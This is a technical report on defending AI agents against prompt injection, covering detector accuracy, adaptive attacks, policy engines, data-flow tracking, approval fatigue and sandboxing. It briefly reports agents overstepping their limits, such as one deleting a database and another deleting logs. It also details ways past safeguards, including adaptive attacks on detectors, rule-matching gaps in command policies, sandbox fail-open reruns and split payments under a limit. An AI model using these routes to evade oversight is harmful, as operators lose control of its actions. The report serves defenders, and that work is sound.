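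Detectors that raised many false alarms on AgentDojo also tended to do so on τ-bench, but their detection rates on one benchmark were a poor guide to their rates on the other. A company can measure false alarms on its own agents' past tool outputs before letting a detector block anything. It may find that settings matter as much as the choice of product. Sheltron's false positive rate on τ-bench fell from 86% to 4% when Liu labeled the outputs as tool results instead of leaving them under a general label.

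### Ten attacks in a million checks

Because attacks are rare, even a detector with a 1% false positive rate can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a company's gateway makes 1,000,000 checks a day, two for every tool call, which covers about 5,000 tasks of 100 calls each. Ten of those checks involve malicious text. The detector catches 95% of attacks and has a false positive rate of 1%.

- Real attacks flagged: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
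- Harmless items flagged: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000
- Share of alerts that are real: 9.5 ÷ 10,009.5 ≈ 0.095%, or one in roughly 1,050

The detector's true positive rate has little effect on this result. Raising it to 100% without changing the false positive rate would add only half a real alert a day. The number of attacks matters more. With 1,000 malicious items a day instead of 10, about one alert in 12 would be real. In the original example, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.001%, or one in 100,000, for half of the alerts to be real.

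Nobody has shown that a detector can do this on agents' traffic. The smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 raised no false alarms on Liu's 1,872 harmless tool outputs, but a sample of that size can't rule out a true rate of 0.16%. At that rate, the hypothetical company would have 1,600 false alarms a day.

False alarms waste analysts' time in audit mode and stop work in block mode. If a detector checks each tool call once, with a 1% chance of a false alarm per check, a task with 100 calls has a 63% chance of at least one interruption. Agents save the most labor on long tasks, which are also the most likely to trigger a false alarm.

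### What happens when the attacker tries again

Repetition also helps attackers. If a detector stops 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 50 times has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50) of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts aren't independent. A detector that catches a text once will normally catch an identical copy, and some targets are harder than others. In tests of Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, close to the 5% in the calculation. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the success rate was 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. Independent attempts would have given 38% and 99%. The formula is fairly accurate for a few attempts but overstates an attacker's chance of success over many.

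However, an adaptive attacker, who learns from each failure, can do better than the formula predicts. Liu's paper and Shire and Kim's both test only fixed sets of attacks and exclude adaptive attackers, which is why Liu describes the detection rates as upper bounds.

### Attackers who adjust to the defense

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection to see how well they held up when attackers adapted to them. Most of the papers proposing these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations, chose a suitable attack for each defense from four families: gradient-based attacks, which use the model's internal gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search, and manual attacks by people. The manual attacks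 came from an online competition with more than 500 participants. The automated attackers had plenty of computing power and could revise each attempt based on the result of the previous one.

Most of the defenses failed more than 90% of the time. Four were detectors that filter a model's inputs or outputs:

- Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor each let the automated search succeed in more than 90% of cases.
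- PIGuard held up somewhat better, at 71%.

The search received the detector's score and verdict after each attempt. The human participants often had much less information, yet they produced hundreds of successful attacks. On a subset of scenarios used to test both, the search succeeded in 69%, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. Adding more detectors didn't solve the problem.

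The difference between results on fixed test sets and results against adaptive attacks is clearest for defenses that change the prompt or the model instead of filtering text. Spotlighting, which marks off parts of the prompt so that the model can distinguish them, let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's standard attacks but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, let through 2% of the standard attacks and 96% of the adaptive ones.

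The MELON detector runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one. If the agent makes the same tool calls, the user's request can't have caused them, so something in the data probably did. The search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without information about how the detector worked, and 95% of the time with it.

Detectors fail so badly here because many of the successful texts read like ordinary workplace notes. Nasr and colleagues point out that these texts didn't look harmful or openly contradict the user. A detector strict enough to flag them would also flag many real workplace notes, causing false alarms like those in the earlier example.

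The study didn't measure how often attacks succeed in practice. It tested whether each defense could be broken, and deliberately disregarded how much computing power or how many attempts this took. The success rates also come from different tests, so PIGuard's 71% doesn't prove that it is the best of the four. The study does show that a near-zero success rate on a fixed test is not a measure of security.

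### How well models resist by themselves

An injection that gets past the detector works only if the model follows it, and models have become much more resistant. Anthropic's July 2026 tests of Claude Opus 5 include a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, with 1,130 attacks chosen because they worked against several models. The benchmark builds on a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran to find injections hidden in the data that agents process. A single attack succeeded against Opus 5 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. Against Muse Spark, the best model from any company other than Anthropic, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 16.5% of the time.

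These attacks did not change during testing, so Anthropic also used Shade, a Gray Swan tool that improves its attacks as it goes. The results below are from 40 coding scenarios with 200 attempts each, with the models' extended reasoning turned on. The probes are Anthropic's own detectors, which inspect tool results before the model acts on them.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success | Attempts that succeeded, with probes | Scenarios with at least one success, with probes |
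|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |

A persistent attacker got through in about a third of the scenarios, a risk that a company would miss if it read only the 0.56% average. The successes were concentrated in certain scenarios. If they had been spread evenly and independently, attacks would have succeeded in about 27 scenarios instead of 13. Some situations are therefore much more dangerous than others, and an average does not show which ones.

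The success rate of prompt injection also depends on the type of task. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed in a restricted coding setting. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance that at least one of 200 attempts would succeed was 78.6%, and Anthropic's safeguards reduced it only to 57.1%. In Anthropic's July test of computer use, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in one of 14 scenarios, with or without probes.

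Anthropic's best result is for agents using a web browser. Professional testers made ten attempts in each of 129 environments. Without safeguards, they succeeded against Opus 5 in 11 environments. "Auto mode" combines the probes, which check incoming data, with a separate classifier that can block dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both. With auto mode on, the testers didn't succeed in any environment. That result is compatible with a true success rate of about 2% of environments, and Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the testers could tune their attacks against auto mode.

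All of these Claude figures come from Anthropic's own testing, including the ones that The Decoder and VentureBeat relay. They are more credible because Gray Swan was involved and the UK and US government AI institutes helped build its benchmark. The comparison with other companies' models is less reliable, because Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some. In the coding test, Shade reused attacks on Opus 5 that it had tuned on earlier models. An attacker who tuned them on Opus 5 itself would probably succeed more often.

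There is less evidence about the detectors that companies buy with a gateway. Liu could test only detectors that outsiders can download, which leaves out commercial ones such as those in Prisma AIRS. Nasr and colleagues tested one commercial detector, Model Armor, and bypassed it. Even some open detectors have accuracy figures that outsiders can't check. Shire and Kim note that ProtectAI and the developer of another open classifier report accuracy on private test sets. In Shire and Kim's ordinary test set, ProtectAI's model caught 86% of the injections at its default threshold, but Liu's test shows that this result is a poor guide to how well it detects injections in tool outputs.

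### Whether an imperfect detector is worth having

Defenders can reasonably argue that even an imperfect detector makes attacks harder, and that every failed attempt can produce an alert. Anthropic makes this point about its own tests, noting that a real attacker doesn't know the target's setup and risks discovery with each attempt. Nasr and colleagues also consider detectors "useful—but limited" and credit them with stopping unsophisticated attacks.

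The coding test supports the claim that probes increase the effort an attack requires. They cut successful attempts against both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 by about two-thirds. For Opus 5, an attacker needed an average of about 560 attempts per success with the probes, compared with about 180 without them.

How much the alerts help depends on how the company responds to them. An attacker with a 5% chance per attempt needs 20 attempts on average and sets off 19 alerts before succeeding. If the company cuts off a session at its third alert, the attacker's chance of getting through falls from 92% over 50 attempts to 1 − 0.95^3, or about 14%, with no improvement to the detector itself.

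Such a rule is practical only if the false positive rate is low. At 1%, a harmless session with 200 checks sets off two alerts on average, and the rule would cut off about a third of these sessions, compared with about one in 900 at 0.1%. If analysts review the alerts instead, the attacker's 19 alerts are mixed in with 10,000 false ones, and an analyst will notice them only if a tool groups alerts by user or source.

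Alerts from failed attempts help least against two kinds of attacker. The first tests texts privately on an open detector, which anyone can download, as Liu did. Failures there produce no alerts at the company that uses the detector. The second attacks many companies at once by planting one text on a public web page that their agents are likely to read. If 50 companies' agents each read it once and each detector independently has a 5% chance of missing it, the attacker has a 92% chance of getting past at least one. Any company whose detector misses the text gets no alert, and each of the others gets only one.

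## Rules and approvals for tool calls

Companies can control what an agent does without judging what it has read, by writing rules for tool calls, limiting the agent's permissions and requiring approval for risky steps. A rule about $500 payments applies however an attacker words the injection that led the model to request one. Willison cites a strict version of this approach from a paper on design patterns for agents, in which untrusted input that an agent has read must have no way to trigger a consequential action. Few useful agents meet that standard, because people want an agent that can read an invoice and then pay it.

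### What a policy engine checks

A policy engine is the software that applies the rules. It receives each tool call from a hook or a gateway before the call runs. Suppose a purchasing agent wants to pay an invoice. A well-informed engine would know five things:

- the agent: the company's purchasing agent
- the user: the clerk who asked for the payment
- the tool: "make payment"
- the arguments: $500 and an account number
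- the data involved: the account number came from an emailed invoice

The engine then allows the call, denies it, or holds it until a person or a second model approves it. A company might allow payments under $1,000 to known suppliers, require approval for payments to new suppliers, and deny payment requests from anyone outside the finance department. The tool and the arguments are in the call itself, but the origin of the data is much harder to establish because an ordinary agent mixes everything it reads into M.

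Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, describes an engine called the Open Agent Passport. Each agent has a "passport", a signed file that lists the actions it may take and limits such as a maximum payment. For every tool call, the engine does the following:

1. It denies the call if the passport is invalid or suspended.
2. It denies the call if the passport doesn't list that kind of action.
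3. It looks up the policy for the action, and denies the call if there isn't one.
4. It denies the call if the agent's owner hasn't passed the identity checks that the policy requires.
5. It compares the arguments with each rule in the policy, and denies the call if any rule forbids it.
6. It asks for approval if the passport requires that, and otherwise allows the call.

Decisions are made without a model, so the same call always gets the same result. The median decision took 53 milliseconds, not counting network time. In March 2026 the "ask" result existed only in the specification, so companies that wanted it had to build it themselves.

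Uchibeke's company tested the engine in a public contest where people tried to talk an AI banking agent into unauthorized transfers. At the easiest level, the policy permitted almost everything, and 74.6% of 788 attempts succeeded. The model never requested a transfer in about a quarter of these attempts, and the engine denied only 5 of the 586 requests it received. At the hardest level, none of 879 attempts succeeded, and nobody won the $5,000 prize.

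At the hardest level, the policy permitted no actions and set a payment limit of $0, so the engine would have denied any transfer, which makes the result less impressive than it sounds. The contest does show that a model is easy to persuade, and that persuading it didn't help once the engine had the final decision. It didn't measure how many bad payments would get past a policy that also has to allow good ones, which a bank would want to know. The engine also checks each call separately, so an attacker could split a large transfer into several that each stay under the limit.

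### OpenAI's command rules for Codex

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI controls its coding agent, Codex, within the company. Codex normally runs commands in a sandbox, and rules determine which commands may run outside it. OpenAI published two of these rules, both of which allow commands to run without approval. The first covers "gh pr view" and "gh pr list", which read pull requests on GitHub. The second covers "kubectl get", "kubectl describe" and "kubectl logs", which inspect programs running on a company's servers through the Kubernetes management system. OpenAI says other rules can block dangerous commands or require approval for them, but it doesn't list those rules.

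A rule consists of the opening words of a command and a result, according to OpenAI's *Rules*. The results are "allow", "prompt" and "forbidden", and if several rules match, Codex applies the strictest. The two published rules would treat these commands as follows:

| Command | Result |
|---|---|
| `gh pr view 7888` | Allowed |
| `gh pr --repo openai/codex view 7888` | No match, because "view" is not the third word |
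| `gh pr merge 7888` | No match |
| `kubectl get pods` | Allowed |
| `kubectl get secrets -o yaml` | Allowed |
| `gh pr list && rm -rf /` | Not allowed, because no rule covers the second half |

A command that matches no rule stays in the sandbox unless Codex gets approval to run it outside. In the last row, Codex splits the line at "&&" and checks each half, so an attacker can't get a destructive command past the rules by attaching it to a harmless one. It splits only simple lines. If a line contains variables, wildcards or redirections, Codex treats it as a single unknown command, and an allow rule for one part of it has no effect.

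The fifth row is a problem because its command prints the passwords and keys stored in Kubernetes, in an encoding that anyone can reverse, but begins with the same two words as a harmless inspection. Kubernetes' own permissions may stop it, and OpenAI may have stricter rules that it hasn't published. Adding a rule that forbids "kubectl get secrets" wouldn't be enough, since `kubectl get -o yaml secrets` does the same thing and still matches only the allow rule. Matching by opening words is therefore safer for allowing commands than for forbidding them, because the user only has to approve one more request when an allow rule fails to match, while a broader allow rule can let the command through when a forbid rule fails to match.

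Rules also get looser when users write their own. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of OpenAI's internal users allowed every command beginning with "python". This rule permits nearly anything, because a Python program can delete files or open network connections. One user had allowed Codex to start a second copy of itself with no sandbox and no approvals. Probably the only dependable remedy is for administrators to impose restrictive rules that users cannot override.

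According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex always requires approval for a call to an MCP tool that is labeled destructive. The MCP server supplies that label, however, so this rule doesn't protect against a malicious server that omits it.

### Whose permissions the agent uses

An assistant that runs under a finance manager's account can open the payroll files because the manager can. It doesn't need those files to summarize an email, but a prompt injection in the email can make it open them. The payroll system receives a request from the manager's account, grants it and logs it under the manager's name.

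Companies can avoid this by giving the agent its own identity. Microsoft Entra Agent ID does this in Entra, the directory where many companies already manage their employees' accounts. An administrator can then grant permissions to one agent, see its sign-ins separately, and disable it without locking anyone out. The agent should get only the permissions its task requires, a rule known as the principle of least privilege. A properly restricted token would have kept the PocketOS agent from deleting the database.

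A separate identity can create the opposite problem if the agent has permissions that the person asking lacks, as with the patching agent that deleted logs for a malicious insider. The safest rule is to allow an action only if both the agent and the person asking have permission for it. This rule would block the insider's request and would also stop an email assistant from opening the manager's payroll files.

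These permissions are still coarse. Uchibeke points out that identity systems establish who an agent is but not which individual calls it may make. An agent with permission to send email can send it to a customer or an attacker, so the company also needs a policy engine to check the recipient.

### Rules that follow the data

A recipient's address may look valid and still come from an attacker. To catch that, the engine has to know where the address came from. The first full design for this was CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2025. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

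1. A planning model reads the user's request, and nothing from outside, and writes a short program containing the tool calls for the task.
2. An interpreter runs the program and stores each tool's output in a variable, which the planning model doesn't read.
3. If the program needs something from a piece of text, it calls a second, "quarantined" model. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
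4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value calculated from others inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, a policy for that tool checks the labels and allows or denies the call.

In the .env example, the planning model would write a program that fetches the documentation page and uses it to answer the question. The hidden instruction would reach only the quarantined model, which can't open files, and the program would contain no step that reads the .env file.

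The labels deal with a subtler attack. Nikolaou and colleagues describe a program that reads a chat channel, extracts Bob's email address, and sends him a note about a meeting. An attacker who posts in the channel can't add a tool call, but might trick the quarantined model into returning the attacker's address, and the program would then send the note there. A policy can prevent this by refusing any recipient address that came from the channel, but that also blocks Bob's real address.

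*SPA* (2026) describes a simpler method, which puts one label on everything the model has read and checks each tool call against that label. After the agent opens one untrusted web page, every tool that requires trusted input stays blocked, even for calls unrelated to the page. CaMeL's separate labels avoid this, but *SPA* notes that with detailed policies, security depends on someone writing a correct and complete policy for each tool.

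The labels can also fail to track some information. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that CaMeL updates a variable's label only on the branch of the program that runs. Suppose a program sets "rich" to true, then changes it to false if an account balance is low. If the balance is high, "rich" stays true, which reveals that the balance isn't low, but "rich" doesn't carry the balance's label. The paper presents an alternative with a computer-checked proof that it prevents this kind of leak.

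### What data tracking costs

CaMeL stops nearly all attacks in tests, but agents that use it complete far fewer tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that in a run on the whole AgentDojo benchmark, none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, a competing system that keeps the usual agent loop, completed 59.

Much of CaMeL's loss in task completion comes from its policies. Garby and colleagues ran AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks three times each. With the policies off, CaMeL solved 67% of them with one model and 71% with another. With the policies on, it solved 37.5% with either model. Some of these tasks require the agent to act on a file's contents, which a policy against untrusted data forbids.

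The two-model design makes agents complete fewer tasks, even without policies. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 112 multi-step professional tasks with five models. The success rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One difficulty is that the planning model has to write code for tool outputs it hasn't seen, so the researchers had to document the format of every tool's output beforehand. Planning ahead is even harder for an agent that operates a computer through its screen. According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for such tasks contain about 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo.

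Whether CaMeL is worth the lost usefulness depends on the model and the attacker. In a second test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, on a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Nearly all of that improvement came from older models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, but 1.5% against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. A company with a recent model would lose a good deal of usefulness for little added protection against a fixed set of attacks. The argument for CaMeL is stronger against adaptive attackers, because the planning model writes the program before it can see the attack, so no wording can add a step.

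The few attacks that still got through CaMeL exploited the handover between agents. The first agent copied text from a website into its instructions for the second, whose planning model then treated the text as a user's request. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by making agents pass instructions and data separately, after which no attack succeeded against any of the five models.

Other designs from 2026 try to recover the lost usefulness:

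- Garby and colleagues' agent, RANDORI, lets the planning model declare in advance that a particular untrusted value may go into a sensitive call. It solved 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, and only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded across three models.
- Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, keep the usual agent loop. Before each call, their system checks whether protected or untrusted data could have influenced it and whether the user's request authorizes its effects. It lost at most three points of task success on eight benchmarks. The version they tested can restore a call that the data check has blocked, if the request authorizes it, so their proofs apply only to a stricter version.
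- CaMeLoT checks the whole program before any of it runs. If a SOC requires the incident response team's approval before anyone isolates a computer, CaMeL would discover a missing approval only when the program reached that step. CaMeLoT rejects the program at the start and tells the planning model what to fix.
- Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, use a compiler to reject faulty agent-written code before it runs, so a rejected action leaves nothing half done. Their agent solved 76.0% of 392 tasks, about as many as an ordinary one, but its restrictions on data flows are an optional extra.

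The PACE result is encouraging because many companies could accept a loss of three points. Li and colleagues also ran a small adaptive attack, which failed on all 30 targets, but this was a much less demanding test than the one Nasr and colleagues used on the detectors they broke.

### Approval fatigue

CaMeL can ask the user to confirm a call instead of denying it outright, but TechSpot warned in 2025 that frequent confirmation requests could frustrate people. Frequent requests can also make the confirmations worthless, because people click "approve" so often that they stop paying attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue."

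Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of these requests are probably for safe commands, so the figure alone proves little. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one routine request in each session with a dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% of the time if they had already seen 50 or more requests. People may be more careful with their own computers than paid testers are, but they would have to be much more careful for manual approval to be a serious safeguard.

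Sandboxing can reduce how often an agent asks for approval. If the operating system confines the agent's commands to one project folder and a few approved servers, most of those commands are safe enough to run without asking. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut permission requests by 84% in internal use. The remaining requests, such as a connection to an unfamiliar server, are the ones that deserve attention. The drawback is that someone has to adjust the sandbox whenever the agent needs a new capability.

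The other answer is approval by a second model. OpenAI's version, Auto-review, handles requests to leave the Codex sandbox. The reviewing model considers what the user wanted, the company's security policy and the likely effect of the action. OpenAI keeps it separate from the main agent because the main agent's job is to finish the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval as one more obstacle. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the results with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

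- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval.
- The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7.
- After 4 of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue. It stopped to ask the user only 3 times, instead of 720.

At these rates, a task of 100 actions has about a 7% chance of at least one denial, compared with the 63% chance of an interruption from a detector with a 1% false alarm rate. The reviewer is less likely to interrupt the task mainly because the sandbox leaves it few actions to review.

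In OpenAI's tests on artificial cases, Auto-review's reviewer stopped 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run malicious code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate fell to 90.2% when the tests included deletion and tampering, although OpenAI considers most of the additional misses minor. The reviewer also stopped 90.3% of cases in which the agent overstepped without an attacker, as the PocketOS agent did. If the reviewer crashes or times out, the action doesn't run. Anthropic's callback and Copilot Studio don't fail closed in this way by default.

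Anthropic's auto mode, which became the default for most Claude Code plans in August 2026, caught 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers, far more than the testers caught. But attackers can prepare for a model in ways the experiment didn't simulate. According to Willison (2026) in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack in August 2026 that got past auto mode in most attempts. OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead Auto-review, and Trębacz and colleagues say it should not be treated as a guarantee.

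### When the permitted action is the attack

Both successful attacks on RANDORI worked the same way. The user had asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent had permission to make payments, and the planning model had approved the use of the file. Garby and colleagues could block the attack only by forbidding payments based on files, which also blocked the legitimate task. One of the two attacks that succeeded in CaMeL's original tests was of the same kind, and CaMeL's developers consider such attacks outside what it is meant to prevent.

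A rule cannot distinguish a permitted action done for the user from the same action done for an attacker if everything it checks is identical. An employee who is allowed to delete logs also passes every check when asking an agent to delete them to hide a theft. A company can limit the damage, for instance by capping payments or requiring approval for new payees. But the approver sees only the amount and account number that the agent took from a file, and needs information from another source, such as a phone call to the supplier, to spot the fraud.

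## How a sandbox isolates an agent's code

A policy engine evaluates a command's wording before the command runs, whereas a sandbox limits what the command can do while running, however it is worded. For example, a Python program in a sandbox can open only the files and connections that the sandbox permits.

Most of this enforcement happens in the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel controls files, memory and network connections, and a program has to request each of them through a system call. Isolation methods differ mainly in which kernel handles those calls and how many of them it allows.

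### Limits on an ordinary process

The lightest sandboxes run the agent's command as a normal process on the user's computer and have the kernel refuse some of its requests. Linux offers several tools for this, and sandboxes usually combine them:

- A namespace gives a process its own view of one part of the system. A process in a separate network namespace, for example, sees no connection to the outside.
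- Bubblewrap is a small program that starts a command inside namespaces and determines which folders appear there and which are read-only.
- Seccomp filters system calls, so the kernel rejects the ones on a list.
- Landlock lets a program permanently give up access to files, for itself and for every program it starts.

On a Mac, the equivalent is Seatbelt, with which the kernel checks a process's requests against a written policy.

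Claude Code uses bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on Macs. According to Anthropic, a sandboxed command can by default write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. It can reach the network only through a proxy that checks each address. But it can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold saved credentials, unless someone blocks them. In the .env example, a single shell command that tries to read the passwords and post them to the attacker would therefore be able to read them. But the sandbox would block the post, even without recognizing the command as malicious, unless the user approved the attacker's address when asked.

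The sandbox also stops commands from changing Claude Code's settings files. Otherwise, a command could add a hook that runs outside the sandbox the next time the agent starts.

A process confined in this way still shares the kernel and most files with everything else on the computer. A serious flaw in the kernel could expose the whole machine. A policy mistake can be nearly as bad. For example, if the policy lets the agent write to a folder of programs that the user later runs, the agent's code will run with the user's full access.

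These sandboxes start almost instantly because no second system has to boot. Anthropic calls its version "low-latency" but doesn't give a figure. The more noticeable drawback is that some software doesn't work inside them. Docker and most database clients fail in Claude Code's sandbox, which tempts developers to make exceptions.

### Containers

A container packages a program with its own set of files and runs it in namespaces, usually with limits on memory and processor time. It uses much the same kernel features as bubblewrap. The practical difference is that an agent in a container starts with the container's files instead of the user's, and can access only the user folders that someone has connected. The whole agent can run inside the container, along with its tools.

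The container still uses the host's kernel. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes a security design for agents that run in containers on Kubernetes. The design assumes that an attacker already controls the agent completely, in which case a single kernel vulnerability is enough to escape from a container. On a shared server, the attacker could then reach the other containers.

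Containers usually rank above process limits such as Seatbelt, but Prasakis (2026) notes in *SideKernel* that which is safer depends on the attack. Both Seatbelt and containers share the host's kernel, but Seatbelt enforces its policy inside that kernel. Prasakis leaves the comparison to future research. A tightly written Seatbelt policy may well be safer than a container with access to the user's entire home folder.

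A container typically starts in under a second, since the kernel is already running, and programs inside it run at close to normal speed.

### gVisor's substitute kernel

gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This substitute kernel is an ordinary program. It answers most of the container's system calls itself and makes only a limited set of requests to the real kernel. An attacker who finds a flaw in gVisor gains control of a program that is itself confined, and needs a second flaw, in the small part of the host's kernel that gVisor uses, to reach the rest of the machine.

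How much gVisor slows a program depends on how often the program makes system calls. In 2019, Ethan Young and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison found that simple system calls took at least 2.2 times as long in gVisor as in an ordinary container, and that opening and closing files took 216 times as long in the worst case they tested. gVisor's developers have since changed how it handles files, so the second figure is probably out of date, but the pattern still helps predict which agents will slow down most. Long calculations run at nearly full speed because they seldom involve the kernel, while a coding agent that installs packages or searches a large project runs slower because it opens thousands of files.

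### Small virtual machines

A virtual machine runs its own complete kernel. Software on the host, called the virtual machine monitor, presents it with what looks like a separate computer, and the processor helps isolate it from the host. An attacker who takes over the virtual machine's kernel is still inside the virtual machine. To get out, the attacker must exploit a flaw in the monitor, in the host's support for virtual machines or in the processor.

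A microVM is a virtual machine stripped down to start quickly. Amazon built Firecracker, the best-known monitor for microVMs, to run customers' code on its cloud services. Kata Containers puts each group of containers in its own small virtual machine. Prasakis points out that E2B and Vercel, which rent out sandboxes for agents, also use microVMs. These companies run strangers' code on shared hardware and would lose a great deal if it escaped, so their choice is decent evidence that the boundary is strong.

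MicroVMs are generally fast, despite virtual machines' reputation for being slow. Amazon's engineers reported in 2020 that Firecracker can start running an application in less than 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 megabytes of memory per machine. One server can create up to 150 of these microVMs a second. An agent that started a new microVM for each of 100 commands would wait about 12.5 seconds in total for them to start, compared with about 0.125 seconds if it used one microVM for the whole task. Those figures are for a minimal Linux system. Loading the agent's tools and copying in a project take longer, and a conventional virtual machine with a full operating system can take many times as long to start.

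On Kubernetes, a company can choose between gVisor and Kata by changing a line in a container's configuration. The Agent Sandbox project, run by a Kubernetes working group, adds a ready-made type of sandbox intended partly for code that a model has written. It can keep a pool of sandboxes running so that an agent doesn't have to wait for a new one. In Podala Narasimha's example, the sandbox has no credentials for the cluster, cannot change its own system files, and can use at most one processor and one gigabyte of memory. It also serves only one session, because a shared sandbox could carry planted text from one user to the next. The design is sensible, but Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of how many attacks it stops or how much it slows an agent down.

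Even the strongest of these boundaries protects only what is outside it. Anthropic warns that an agent that can write to a project can still damage the project, and that the files it reads still go to the model's provider. A virtual machine would not have saved PocketOS's database, because the agent used a valid token to delete it through a cloud service.

### What is inside the boundary

Buyers tend to ask which isolation method a product uses. They should also ask which parts of the agent the method isolates and whether isolation is switched on.

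As of December 2026, Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. When a developer turns it on, it covers shell commands and the programs they start, according to Anthropic's documentation. It doesn't cover the agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files or fetching web pages, which follow permission rules instead. If an administrator blocks sandboxed commands from reading a file of passwords, the built-in reading tool can still open it unless a separate rule forbids that. The web tool can also connect to addresses that the sandbox would refuse. Hooks and local MCP servers run with the user's full access, so the sandbox doesn't restrict a malicious server that a developer has installed.

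The sandbox also fails open, meaning that Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed if a required component is missing or the computer runs Windows without its built-in Linux system. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the model can submit it again to run outside. The user or auto mode's classifier normally decides whether to allow this, but a permission rule that already allows the command also covers the second attempt, so no prompt appears. A developer who has allowed every "python" command has therefore allowed those commands outside the sandbox too, probably without realizing it.

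Administrators can change all of this with three settings that developers cannot override. The first turns the sandbox on, the second prevents Claude Code from starting without it, and the third prevents failed commands from being rerun outside it. The second setting blocks anyone running Claude Code directly on Windows, so a company with Windows laptops has to move those users into the Linux system or a container before enabling that setting. Developers can still list commands that always run outside the sandbox, and no setting reserves this list for administrators.

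To confine the file tools, MCP servers and hooks too, a company has to run the entire Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's "sandbox runtime", which is still in beta and applies the bubblewrap or Seatbelt limits to a whole program. Anthropic considers the built-in sandbox insufficient for agents that run unattended and recommends one of these wider boundaries. But Claude Code can enforce only the built-in sandbox, so a company that wants everyone to use a container needs its device management software to stop people from running Claude Code anywhere else.

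OpenAI made the opposite choice about the default. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, as it stood in June 2026, describes a sandbox that Codex applies automatically, to its built-in file operations as well as to commands. It has a version for Windows too. Users choose among three modes:

- In "read-only" mode, Codex can look at files but needs approval to edit them or run commands.
- In "workspace-write" mode, the usual one for local work, it can edit files in the project and run routine commands there.
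- In "danger-full-access" mode, it has no sandbox at all.

The underlying technology on Linux and Macs is much the same as Claude Code's. The difference is in the default settings, which many developers are likely to keep.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) argues that the strength of a product's isolation should depend on how well its users can supervise the agent. A developer can usually tell what a shell command will do, so Claude Code can ask before running it. Most users of Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for general office work, can't tell, so Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that can access only the folders the user has chosen. On the claude.ai website, the model's code runs in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, and Anthropic discards the files after each session.

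| Product | Boundary | On by default | What is inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Process limits | No | Shell commands |
| Codex | Process limits | Yes | Commands and built-in file operations |
| claude.ai | gVisor container | Yes | Code the model runs |
| Claude Cowork | Virtual machine | Yes | Code the agent runs, but not the agent loop or local MCP servers |

In Cowork's first version, the agent loop also ran inside the virtual machine, and nothing outside had the authority to grant an exception. Anthropic moved the loop outside because the whole product stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still confines the code the agent runs.

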